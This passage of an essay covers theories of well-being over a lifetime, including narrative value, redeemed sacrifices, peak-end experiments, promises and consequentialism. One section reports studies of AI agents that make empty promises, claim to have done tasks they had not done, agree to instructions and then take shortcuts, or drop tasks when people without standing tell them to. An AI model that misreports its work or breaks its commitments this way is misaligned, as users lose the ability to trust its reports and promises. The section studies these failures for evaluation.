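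The formula does explain why the two marriage cases differ. When the first marriage survives, the arguments and counselling contribute to the later happiness, so they have positive narrative value. When it ends and nothing is gained from it, they contribute nothing, and the later happiness depends more on the luck of meeting someone compatible. If the divorced person had learned something that helped her second marriage, the early years would score higher, because they would have contributed to a goal she didn't yet have.

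The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested a harder case. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. Neither helps bring about the change, but the first life still seems preferable. Kauppinen tentatively replies that people who identify with a group may share in its story, so that the group's success or failure affects the value of their own lives. This stretches the formula a long way, because the men contributed nothing to the result and it is unclear how they could deserve it. The case is easier to explain if improvement is good in itself.

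### Sacrifices and sunk costs

Portmore's "Not-for-Naught View" (*Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, 2007) is that the redemption of a person's sacrifices is good for her in itself, and better the closer they come to being fully redeemed. A person makes a sacrifice when she deliberately chooses something worse for herself to make an end she desires more likely. Suppose a dog bites a lonely man, and he meets the love of his life in the emergency room. The bite was useful, but he didn't choose it, so there was no sacrifice to redeem. Velleman's view is broader, since he thinks we can redeem accidents by learning from them.

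Portmore measures what people have invested in a goal by how much they gave up for it, not by how hard they worked. If effort were the measure, reading the complete works of an author whose books required more trips to the library would be better than reading those of an equally rewarding author. In another of his examples, which Kauppinen discusses, Fred and Greg train equally hard for the Olympics. Fred loves training alone, while Greg would rather be with his family. Portmore thinks a medal would benefit Greg more. Kauppinen agrees, but on his account this is because Greg needs more willpower, which makes his success more deserved.

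If redemption is good for us, past sacrifices can give us a reason to continue with a project. This conflicts with the usual advice to ignore sunk costs, which are costs we can no longer recover. Suppose a woman has spent four hard years on a novel. Finishing it would add 6 units of value to the rest of her life, and giving it up for a new job would add 8. If redeeming the four years is worth another 3, finishing is better by 9 to 8. Critics will say that the four years are gone either way, so they shouldn't affect her choice.

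Portmore accepts that honouring sunk costs can be rational, and counts this in favour of his view. Thomas Kelly argued in 2004 that although we can't change what we gave up, our present choices may settle whether we gave it up in vain, and that it can be reasonable to care about this. That is a good answer to the claim that the past can't matter because it is fixed. Ryan Doody later defended honouring sunk costs on the grounds that we want other people to see us as reliable partners, and dropping a costly project can reveal poor judgement. But this argument concerns reputation, so it would work even if redemption were worth nothing.

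Ben Bradley asks why prudence shouldn't be concerned only with the future, since someone who chooses the best future available to her hardly seems imprudent. Kauppinen answers with an imaginary Martin Luther Bling, whose life matches Martin Luther King's until 1966. Bling then sells his name to advertisers and opens a segregated theme park, which undermines the civil rights movement. His last three years are happier than King's, but Kauppinen thinks Bling's life as a whole is worse for him. The example would be more convincing if Bling had merely wasted his earlier work. He also betrays a great cause, and our disapproval of that may affect our judgement of how well his life went for him.

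Berg, in *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, challenges the idea that past investment should matter much. She quotes Kauppinen's claim that after twelve years of studying philosophy, it may be rational to prefer work as a philosopher to a somewhat more satisfying life as a lifeguard, simply to avoid wasting those years. Berg's own example is Tasha, a consultant who has worked hard to become good at bowling and could turn professional. Tasha might reasonably stay an amateur and keep her quieter life, and Berg concludes that it is sometimes fine to leave our sacrifices unredeemed.

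Portmore can agree, because the good of redemption may be smaller than the goods Tasha would lose. His view also gives little support to hopeless projects, since continuing with them adds new sacrifices without redeeming the old ones. If the novelist has only an even chance of redeeming her four years, the expected value of redemption is 1.5, and the new job is better than continuing with the novel, 8 to 7.5. She might also use her writing experience in the new job, which would redeem some of those years without the novel.

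### Objections to narrative views

Galen Strawson denies both that everyone experiences life as a story and that everyone should. He says he doesn't see his own life this way, and he thinks doing so may be bad for us. This is a serious objection to anyone who thinks that living well involves telling ourselves a story about our lives. It is a weaker objection to Velleman and Kauppinen, whose claims are about how events are actually related. A person can learn from her first business and succeed in her second without ever thinking of her life as a story. Kauppinen points out that someone like Strawson could have a life high in narrative value.

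In *Narrative and Personal Good*, Rosati (2010) raises a different problem, which is that narrative relations may add nothing to more familiar goods. We can say that a pianist's success means her years of study weren't wasted, but perhaps she benefits only from having achieved something worthwhile. Kauppinen can point to failures that help with later goals. Someone who fails as a songwriter and becomes a good music teacher never achieves her original goal, so counting her achievements would leave out the connection between the two careers. But Rosati doubts whether that connection benefits the person. She suggests that telling stories about our lives helps us maintain a sense of worth and direction, especially after failures.

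Samuel Clark accepts that the shape of a life matters but explains it by self-realisation, the development and expression of a person's capacities over time. On this view, Maria's life is better than James's because she becomes what she had the potential to be, whether or not that makes a good story. Self-realisation also explains why order matters, since abilities take time to grow. But Liu thinks self-realisation is too broad to identify what is special about redemption, because people can also realise themselves through achievements that don't redeem anything. The two explanations are compatible, and a misfortune may count for less partly because the person grew through it.

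More broadly, Berg objects that narrative views allow too few kinds of good life. She describes Andy, who rises from dock worker to national union president, and Crystal, who moves happily between jobs, hobbies and relationships because she wants to try everything once. Andy's life makes the better story, but Berg doesn't think it is clearly better for him than Crystal's is for her. If defenders of narrative views relaxed their standards so that Crystal's life also counted as a good story, almost any life would count, and we would learn little from the theory that we couldn't learn by asking whether people are happy or successful.

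She also worries about using stories to make decisions. In her example, Michael, a new science teacher, is choosing between tutoring and a soup kitchen, between bioethics and graphic novels, and between a chemistry group and kickball. If he always picks the option that best fits his career, each choice may be sensible, but together they will give him a very narrow life.

Kauppinen replies in *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives* that a theory of what makes lives good needn't tell us to aim at a good story, just as a hedonist needn't tell us to think about pleasure all the time. He also argues that the best stories contain varied projects that support one another, which gives Michael a reason to try kickball. Andy's and Crystal's lives differ in adventure, novelty and commitment as well as in how coherent they are. Kauppinen says that a fair test would keep these other goods roughly equal.

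Kauppinen therefore compares two versions of Crystal with the same jobs and interests. Coherent Crystal's experience as a social worker makes her a better barista, and her study of philosophy gives her insights into art history. Scattered Crystal does equally well at her jobs, perhaps because of natural talent, but nothing she learns in one part of her life helps in another. He thinks Coherent Crystal is clearly better off.

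The test still isn't quite fair, because Scattered Crystal completely forgets each interest when she moves on and never gains Coherent Crystal's insights. We could prefer Coherent Crystal's life simply because she understands more. To remove that difference, we would have to give Scattered Crystal the same insights from an unrelated source, such as an encyclopedia. Our judgement would then depend, as in Velleman's example, on whether it matters where a lesson comes from.

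## How people judge endings and declines

Philosophers who argue about rising lives and redeemed failures rely heavily on how readers react to invented cases. Psychologists have collected similar judgements from volunteers and hospital patients about experiences lasting from a minute to a lifetime. Much of their research compares experienced utility (how good or bad an experience is while it happens) with remembered utility (how good or bad the person later judges it to have been).

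### A longer trial with a milder end

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the students put the other hand through the same 60 seconds, then kept it in for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. They rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 on a dial. The average was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds, though most students were still uncomfortable.

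The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, although it included all the discomfort of the short one plus a milder half minute. The milder end seems to explain this. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second version without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

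The researchers explain these choices by the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment. If we average the two, the short trial scores 8.4 for discomfort and the long one about 7. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of an episode has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choices. On average, they also wrongly remembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall.

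Bad memory can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people read someone else's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though they could see all the numbers.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested adding a milder ending to a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. For a randomly chosen half of 682 outpatients, the doctor let the tip of the camera rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes than the others (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated their total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9).

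Over the next five years or so, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the other group. That difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found.

This trial doesn't clearly show people preferring more pain. Multiplying each group's average pain by its average duration gives about 97 for the extended procedure and 99 for the standard one, so the patients with better memories may not have suffered more in total. Their memories also fit the peak-end rule only loosely. Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with pain at the end and 0.32 with pain at the start. Its correlation with duration was only 0.10, so the trial is better evidence for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. *Prolonging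 Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025) describes the average as information that people retain but don't use in judging an experience, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from this literature. The peak and end correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, and duration had almost no correlation with them. But the average of the whole experience predicted the evaluations about equally well. Since people who are happier on average tend to have happier peaks and ends too, a high correlation doesn't show that people give those moments too much weight.

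To test whether people give extra weight to their happiest and last moments, researchers first have to account for the average. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,889 people in German and Polish samples, who reported how happy they were several times a day for four weeks. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". Average happiness over the four weeks accounted for 45.7% of the variation in these ratings, and adding each person's happiest and last moments raised this to 48.1%. Some participants also estimated their own average answer. The happiest and last moments made no detectable difference to these estimates, although the happiest day and the happiest week still did. People can apparently report something close to an average when asked for one.

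The rule may also depend on how intense an experience is and how long ago it happened. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites evidence that the influence of peaks and ends weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks afterwards. It also cites a study of three national samples in which people judging a whole day largely ignored how it ended. So we can't assume that people judge a marriage or a career the way they judged the cold-water trials.

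### Choosing sequences in advance

In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked people to choose between experiences they hadn't yet had, so distorted memories could not explain their choices. Most of the 95 Harvard students in one survey preferred dinner at a fancy French restaurant to dinner at a local Greek one. Of those who did, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when choosing the order in which to have both dinners, 57% put the French dinner second.

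In another survey, 48 museum visitors scheduled a weekend with an unpleasant aunt and a weekend with friends. When the visits were on the coming weekend and the one after, 90% chose to see the aunt first. Only 52% did so when the second visit was six months away. Loewenstein and Prelec think people prefer improvement when they see events as a single sequence, but that a long gap makes them less likely to see events that way, so impatience has more influence.

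Their model values a sequence by its total utility, how much it improves, and how evenly it spreads the good things:

V = (u₁ + … + uₙ) + β(d₁ + … + dₙ) + σ(|d₁| + … + |dₙ|)

Here u is the utility of each period, and d is the utility the person would have received by then if the total had been spread evenly, minus what they have actually received. A positive d means more than an even share is still to come. Someone with a positive β likes improvement, and someone with a negative σ likes good things to be evenly spread.

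In the five-week rising history, an even spread would give 3 a week. After one week the person has received 1, so d is 2. At the end of the next four weeks, d is 3, 3, 2 and 0. The table uses illustrative values of 0.2 for β and −0.1 for σ.

| History | Total | Sum of d | Sum of d, ignoring signs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
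| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 15 | −10 | 10 | 12 |

If σ were zero, the model would reduce to a weighted sum. With β at 0.2, the five weeks would have weights of 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. Someone could therefore prefer the rising history while valuing each week independently, as long as later weeks count for more. We need a different kind of evidence to show that people value some periods in light of others.

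Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 museum visitors to plan five Saturday dinners. When every other dinner was at home, 88% wanted a French restaurant on the third Saturday rather than the first. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, 51% wanted the French restaurant on the first. The lobster dinner is the same in both options, so it would not affect the choice if people compared weighted sums of the dinners' values. Yet at least 20 of the 51 people must have changed their minds because of it.

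In a larger test, 52 visitors rated 30 possible orders of the same five weekends, of which one was very enjoyable, two were moderately enjoyable and two were boring. Forty of the visitors had a positive β, and 35 had a negative σ. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for a standard discounting formula, even when that formula could give later weekends more weight. But since every order contained the same weekends, we can't tell from the ratings how much enjoyment anyone would give up for a better order.

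These choices also can't show whether people value improvement in itself. Loewenstein and Prelec point out that seeing the aunt first ends the dread of seeing her and leaves the friends to look forward to. People also get used to their circumstances and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, so a decline may feel worse than its separate parts suggest. In either case the improving order contains more momentary well-being, so even someone who holds the additive view should prefer it. The participants had no reason to imagine that the two orders contained equal total well-being once these effects were counted.

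### Lives that end at a high point

In three studies reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young. They also found that people rated a terrible life as more desirable with some moderately bad years added at the end than without them, and they named this effect after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn.

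Suppose a woman lives for thirty years at a level of 9, and could live for another five at a level of 6. The extra years would raise her total from 270 to 300 but lower her average from 9 to about 8.6. Participants who judged lives by their average would show the James Dean effect even if they didn't care about endings. Averaging can't fully explain the effect, though, because moderate years mattered less when the researchers put them in the middle of a life, where they would have changed the average just as much.

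Judging by the average may not be a mistake. Someone asked how hot a week was will give a lower answer if it included a cooler day, without thinking that the cooler day removed any heat. Participants may similarly have taken the quality of a life to mean how good it was from year to year, rather than how much good it contained. This reasoning doesn't justify the cold-water students' choice, because they were choosing which experience to go through again.

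*What makes a life meaningful?* uses cases closer to those philosophers discuss. In its second study, which draws on Kauppinen's work, people's judgements of how meaningful a life was depended on the order of its parts and on whether they formed a coherent whole. This suggests that ordinary people share some of the reactions narrative theorists describe. It doesn't show that they think a coherent life is better for the person living it, since a life can be meaningful without going well. Participants' moral views also affected their answers, which is a problem for Kauppinen's example of Joan and her clinic.

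### Mistakes or values

Kahneman and colleagues regard the cold-water choices as mistakes. They appeal to temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse. Nothing the students said suggested that the extra half minute had any advantage. They also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would rather keep a hand in the slowly warming water. Kahneman and colleagues didn't test this, but it seems plausible.

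Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) go further and treat adding up the moments as the natural standard for judging a whole episode. Their argument uses a series of painful injections, in which having nine instead of seven adds the pain of two injections. This assumes that how bad one injection is doesn't depend on the others, which people who care about shape may deny. Monotonicity is a weaker principle, and someone can accept it without thinking that the value of a life is a sum.

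The main philosophical defences of shape give little support to choosing the long trial. Suppose each half minute scores −8 in the short trial, and the extra half minute in the long trial scores −6. The totals are −16 and −22. If we also add k times the improvement from the first half minute to the last, the long trial gains 2k, so it scores higher only if k is greater than 3, well above the limit of 1 that Glasgow's view suggests. A relational theorist would also find nothing in the extra half minute that redeems the first sixty seconds.

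We can therefore call the students' choices mistakes and still believe that rising lives are better. But the same habit may produce both judgements. If people give endings too much weight even when they can see all the numbers, Velleman's rising life may appeal to them partly because it ends in a peaceful retirement, apart from the other features that *It's Not the Slope that Matters* proposes.

Researchers can test whether a preference is a mistake or a considered value by showing people both histories side by side and pointing out that one contains everything bad in the other plus more. The preference should become less common if it is a mistake and persist if it is a considered value. The James Dean effect would probably become less common. If the shorter life is better for the woman in the example, then dying at thirty was good for her, and a stranger who pulled her out of the way of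 a car would have made her life worse. Some participants might accept this, but they would be claiming much more than that her last years were less impressive than the others.

Asking people who have had both experiences doesn't settle which is better. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to extra pain just to improve their memory of a procedure, yet their results suggest that patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one. We normally trust experience over a written description, but here patients' evaluation of their experience is faulty. The philosopher John Broome asks in *More pain or less?* (1996) whether doctors should prolong pain in such cases. Redelmeier and colleagues offer a reason to do so that doesn't depend on the shape of the episode: bad memories are unpleasant in themselves and may put people off useful treatment. If a few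 extra minutes of mild pain prevent enough later distress, a doctor who adds up the patient's good and bad moments could recommend them.

Testing whether people value the relations between events requires a different comparison. Researchers could give the two café owners identical well-being scores throughout and vary only whether the later success came from the lesson or from an inheritance. The peak-end rule predicts no difference between these lives, because their peaks and ends are the same. If people agreed that the scores were equal but still preferred the life in which the lesson led to success, and would accept a slightly lower total score for it, their preference would be much harder to dismiss as a habit of overweighting endings.

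## Promises and other values that depend on the past

Ana and Ben are both free on Saturday morning, when their neighbour Carmen is moving house. Last week Ana promised to help her, but Ben made no promise. Ben would be doing Carmen a favour by helping, whereas Ana owes her that help. Their surroundings that morning may not show this difference. The promise may have left traces, such as a text message or Ana's memory of it, but the obligation doesn't depend on them. If Ana deleted the message and forgot the conversation, she would still owe Carmen her help, though she might have an excuse for not giving it.

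Promises depend on the past in a simpler way than redemption does. To know what Ana ought to do, we need a record of her promise to Carmen and of whether Carmen has since released her from it. Whether a later success redeems a failure depends on how a whole series of events fits together. Neither keeping a promise nor redeeming a failure requires anyone's well-being to rise.

### Historical and end-state principles

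In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished historical principles of justice from end-state principles. Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution is just depends on its structure, such as how equal it is. Under a historical principle, it also depends on how the distribution came about, because what people did earlier can affect what they now deserve or have a right to. If two people each have a bicycle, and one bought hers while the other stole his, an end-state principle based only on the size of their shares doesn't distinguish between them.

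Some reasons for action depend on the past. What someone deserves depends on what she has done, and whether she is entitled to something depends on how she got it. You owe gratitude to the neighbour who drove you to hospital, not to an equally kind neighbour who was away that night. If you broke a window, you have a reason to repair it that a passer-by lacks. Promises are unusual among these because people take on the obligation deliberately. An archived Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on promises describes these obligations as voluntary and, at least on first reflection, created immediately by an act of will.

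Philosophers disagree about how a promise creates an obligation. Scanlon's *Promising* (1998) contrasts theories that appeal to the rules of a social practice with theories on which breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Even on the second kind of theory, Carmen's expectation of Ana matters partly because of how Ana gave it to her, so the obligation depends on the past as well as the present. Suppose Carmen misheard Ben and is counting on him just as much as on Ana. Ben should probably correct her, but he wouldn't be breaking his word by staying at home.

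### The life of a promise

Computer scientists have a compact way of writing down a commitment, which Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, use for AI assistants:

c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩

Here A owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds. In the example, Ana owes Carmen help with the move once Saturday morning comes.

A promise can be defective from the moment someone makes it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI agent's promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or the way it runs could carry out the action when the time comes. Ana's promise would have a similar defect if she had already booked a flight for that morning and couldn't change it.

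Carmen can release Ana from her promise before Saturday. Ben can't, and neither can Ana's boss, however senior. Carmen could also ask her sister to decide for her, and the sister could then release Ana. Wei and colleagues call this power "standing". A person has standing over a particular promise, so Ben might have it over a promise Ana made to him but not over this one.

Unless someone entitled to release Ana from her promise does so, it falls due on Saturday. She keeps it if she turns up and breaks it if she stays in bed without a good excuse. If Carmen had released her on Thursday, staying in bed would have been fine. A reward machine, an automaton that tracks the stage a task has reached, can store the information needed to tell these cases apart.

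After breaking the promise, Ana can try to make amends by apologising and helping Carmen unpack on Sunday. But making amends is different from keeping the promise. Suppose a scoring system subtracted 10 points for breaking her word and added 10 for making amends. Breaking the promise and making amends would then score the same as keeping it. We could avoid this by giving fewer points for amends, but the total would still leave out that Ana owes them only because of what she did. A bonus for each kept promise would also give her a reason to make promises nobody needs.

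### Breaking one promise to prevent two breaches

We might think of promise-keeping as something to promote, so that the more promises people keep, the better. Or we might think of a promise as a constraint on the person who made it. These views conflict in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry, where Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. If the promises matter equally and nothing else is at stake, promoting promise-keeping means that Abe should break his promise, but according to common sense he should keep it.

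Nozick made the same point about rights. A "utilitarianism of rights" would require you to kill one innocent person if this prevented someone else from killing two. He thought rights are instead side constraints, which you may not violate even to reduce the total number of violations.

Some philosophers think that consequentialism, which tells us to bring about the best available outcome, can accommodate such constraints. James Dreier, quoted in *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011), explains how to "consequentialize" a moral theory by building whatever it considers relevant about an action into the action's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad outcome. This works only if an outcome includes everything that would be true if the person acted, including the act itself.

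Douglas Portmore seeks a ranking of outcomes that lets consequentialism match common sense about which acts are right. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* explains that this approach is appealing because it first ranks the worlds a person could bring about, then requires her to bring about the one she ought to prefer.

In Abe's case, it isn't enough to call a broken promise bad, because two broken promises are worse than one. The ranking has to be relative to the agent. For example, a bystander might count every broken promise as −10, while Abe counts his own as −30 and other people's as −10.

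| | Who breaks a promise | Bystander's score | Abe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe keeps his promise | Bert and Carl | −20 | −20 |
| Abe breaks his promise | Abe | −10 | −30 |

Abe now has reason to keep his promise, although the bystander would prefer him to break it. The entry justifies this by saying that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises. With these numbers, though, he should still break his promise to prevent four breaches by other people. A constraint that no number of other people's breaches could outweigh would need a ranking that gives absolute priority to avoiding Abe's own.

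The account in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* allows value to be relative to time as well as to the agent. Suppose Abe can avoid breaking two of his own promises next week only by breaking one today. Each of his own breaches counts as −30, so the agent-relative ranking favors breaking today's promise. If he should keep it, today's breach must count as worse, from today's standpoint, than next week's two breaches together. Common sense is less clear here, because Abe is responsible for all three promises. A fixed ranking could also favor keeping today's promise if it treated early breaches as much worse than later ones. But looking back in old age, Abe would have little reason to think that one broken promise in his twenties was worse than two in his fifties.

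### Brown's three conditions

Brown argues that some moral theories cannot be treated this way, however we describe outcomes. He counts a theory as consequentialist only if there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are all and only the highest-ranked ones. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

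Agent neutrality requires the same options to be right for anyone facing the same choice. The second condition rules out moral dilemmas by requiring every choice to include at least one right option. Under the third, dominance, if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y can't be right in any other choice that includes x.

To show that these conditions are enough, Brown builds a ranking from choices between pairs. He counts y as at least as good as x if y is right when the only options are x and y. Because there are no dilemmas, this ranks every pair. To see that the ranking is also consistent, suppose y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then x is right and z is wrong when they are the only options, so by dominance z is also wrong when all three are available. If y were right among the three, z would also be wrong in a choice between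 just y and z, which it isn't. So y is wrong among the three, and the same reasoning rules out x. That leaves no right option, which contradicts the ban on dilemmas.

Constraints on promise-breaking violate agent neutrality. If exactly one of Abe and Bert had to break a promise, Abe should choose the world in which Bert does, and Bert should choose the world in which Abe does. An absolute ban can also create dilemmas. If Abe has promised two people to be in different places at noon, and neither will release him, he can't avoid doing wrong.

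Dominance fails for theories that require us only to do well enough. Brown imagines one on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong and the one worth 100 is right. If we replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60, the cut-off falls to 80 and the options worth 80 and 100 are both right, so no fixed ranking of the options gives the results in both cases.

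One reply is that everyone should maximise the same thing, the good relative to themselves, as every runner in a race aims to win. Brown objects that this doesn't give us one ranking, because what each person should do depends on how outcomes compare relative to that person. Facts about what Abe and Bert should do therefore don't settle whether Abe's breach is worse relative to Abe than Bert's is relative to Bert, and many different rankings fit the theory equally well.

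This is a good objection to calling such theories consequentialist, but it matters less if we only want to guide one agent. Abe can act on his own ranking without knowing how it compares with Bert's. Brown also acknowledges that agent neutrality might have no force if we considered only realistic choices, because two people may never face a choice between exactly the same worlds. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard disputes Brown's conclusion more directly, arguing that a consequentialist theory can include constraints while keeping value agent-neutral.

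Even if the right act always leads to the highest-ranked world available, that may not be why it is right. Ana should help because she owes it to Carmen, and a high score for worlds in which Ana helps doesn't explain that. Brown sets this issue aside by defining consequentialism only in terms of which acts are right.

### Testing whether AI agents keep commitments

Several recent experiments have tested commitments made by AI agents based on language models. To see whether models made promises they could keep, Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay rent the next morning, to models that had no way to act later. Four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of their responses, either by making an empty promise (37.2%) or by claiming to have done something they hadn't (8.7%). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, though it also judged the responses.

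The automatic checker sometimes mistook a refusal or a question for a promise. Even after correcting for this, the small models' failure rate would be at least 31.5%. Telling these models that they could act only when the user wrote to them reduced the measured rate to 25.0%. When they had a scheduling tool, the same kind of information did not change their failure rate.

Models can also break commitments that they could easily keep. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked older models to open files one at a time. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then took a shortcut. Shin argues that the way developers train models makes such gaps inevitable, but his results count against such a broad claim. Across models, compliance was 97% when the task was to keep an audit trail, and removing the tools that allowed the shortcut raised compliance with the file instruction from 0% to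 75%.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-round games where breaking a commitment could benefit the player. They gave the models public announcements, then let them choose their actions privately. The models departed from the announcements in 56.6% of cases. But the researchers had written the announcements, so it isn't clear that the models were breaking promises of their own.

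In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents plan privately, make their own announcements and then act, over ten rounds. How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. When all five used Claude Opus 4.6, they never broke it in a game that rewarded matching effort, but broke it 61.9% of the time in one where somebody had to volunteer to bear a cost. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%.

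A high rate of broken announcements can be harmless. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents departed from their announcements 98.4% of the time, mostly by announcing an expensive meal and ordering a cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Nobody at the table would want to hold a friend to such an announcement, so it is hardly a promise in the sense that Ana's was.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2025) tracked promises in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Four models played eight games each, and their average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% to 51.2%. The models broke 66–76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral. Some of the broken promises may be due to incompetence, because the researchers counted failures to act as broken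 promises, and models playing this game often gave invalid orders, especially for support moves.

Keeping a promise also requires remembering it at the right time. In Liu and Gabriel's *PM-Bench* (2026), eight models worked through a simulated week with 81 scored tasks and 11 cancellations or other changes. The best score was 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missing tasks and doing them when they aren't due. Set-ups that caught more of the due tasks often did so by acting too readily. When the models kept a running list of remaining tasks, they acted less often when nothing was due.

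Wei and colleagues tested the whole sequence from promise to release in 1,440 scripted office chats. Each chat began with an assistant promising a colleague to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final. In most of the chats, someone then tried to cancel. When given no instructions about who could cancel, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69% of runs after the colleague who had received the promise cancelled it. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never made that mistake, but it dropped the task in 89% of runs when a different colleague told it to, as did GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%.

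A short policy saying who could cancel a task largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person, but it didn't stop smaller ones from carrying out cancelled tasks. Reminding a model whom it had promised could make this worse. Gemma's rate of carrying out cancelled tasks rose from 53% to 74%, apparently because the reminder still listed the promise as open after Gemma had been released from it.

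The researchers then let five of the models keep their own ledger of promises and changes. Gemma's rate of carrying out cancelled tasks fell to 4%, and Qwen3.5-9B's average rate across cancellations by the colleague or her delegate fell from 67% to 6%. Without the policy, however, the models often recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them, so they needed both the ledger and the policy. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both.

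## Whether the value of a whole can be assigned to its moments

When Ana turns up to help Carmen, we can credit her with keeping a promise that morning, even though she made it a week earlier. Some philosophers treat redemption the same way. They accept that a later success can make a life better by redeeming an earlier failure, but think this extra value belongs to particular moments. Lifetime well-being could then still be the sum of momentary well-being.

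Suppose the bad years after the woman's first café fails score −10 in total, and the later good years score 40, whether they come from a second café or an inheritance. Suppose also that redeeming the failure makes her life better by 5. That 5 could be assigned in at least three ways.

| Where the extra value goes | Bad years | Good years | Life as a whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the whole life | −10 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
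| To the later success | −10 | 45 | 0 | 35 |
| To the earlier failure | −5 | 40 | 0 | 35 |

Each option ranks this life above the one with the inheritance, which is worth 30. Velleman's view is closest to the option that gives the 5 to the whole life, the only option inconsistent with the additive view.

### Atomism and holism

The additive view often comes as part of a larger view called atomism. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, describes atomism as a combination of three claims:

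- Momentary well-being is more basic than well-being over longer periods, and doesn't derive from it.
- How well someone is faring at a time depends only on what that time is like in itself.
- Well-being over a period is a simple function of well-being at its moments, and this function ignores their order.

Holists reject at least one of these claims. As Fletcher classifies them, Velleman thinks that each moment's value is independent of other times but that order matters when we combine those values, while Dorsey and Kauppinen let other times affect how good a moment is but ignore order when combining the values.

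Atomism and the additive view are different. An atomist could reject the sum and use an average instead, since an average also ignores order. Someone who adds the 5 to the value of the later success keeps the sum but has to admit that a moment's value can depend on other times.

The hedonist Fred Feldman gives the clearest picture of independent parts. His building blocks are states such as Jones being happy to degree 12 at noon on a certain day. Each adds a fixed amount to the value of Jones's life, whatever else happens in it. Raibley explains that if happiness taken in wicked acts turned out to be worthless, Feldman would conclude that we had chosen the wrong building blocks, and that the real ones include what the happiness is about. This protects atomism from counterexamples, but a holist can then ask why the building blocks shouldn't also include the person's past.

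### What a sum requires

Broome, in *The value of living longer*, defines separability of times as a double condition. We must be able to value each time independently of the others, and these values must together determine the value of the whole. For one person's life, his formula reduces to

W = F(v₁(w₁), v₂(w₂), …, v_T(w_T))

where each v is a value for one time, and F goes up whenever any of those values does. Broome's own version covers a whole population, so each v depends on the well-being of everyone alive at that time.

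For a single life, this condition is weak. If lifetime well-being depends only on the levels of momentary well-being, the condition holds as long as more well-being at any time always makes the life better when the other levels stay the same. King points out that the additive view entails a principle like this, but that many of the view's critics accept it too.

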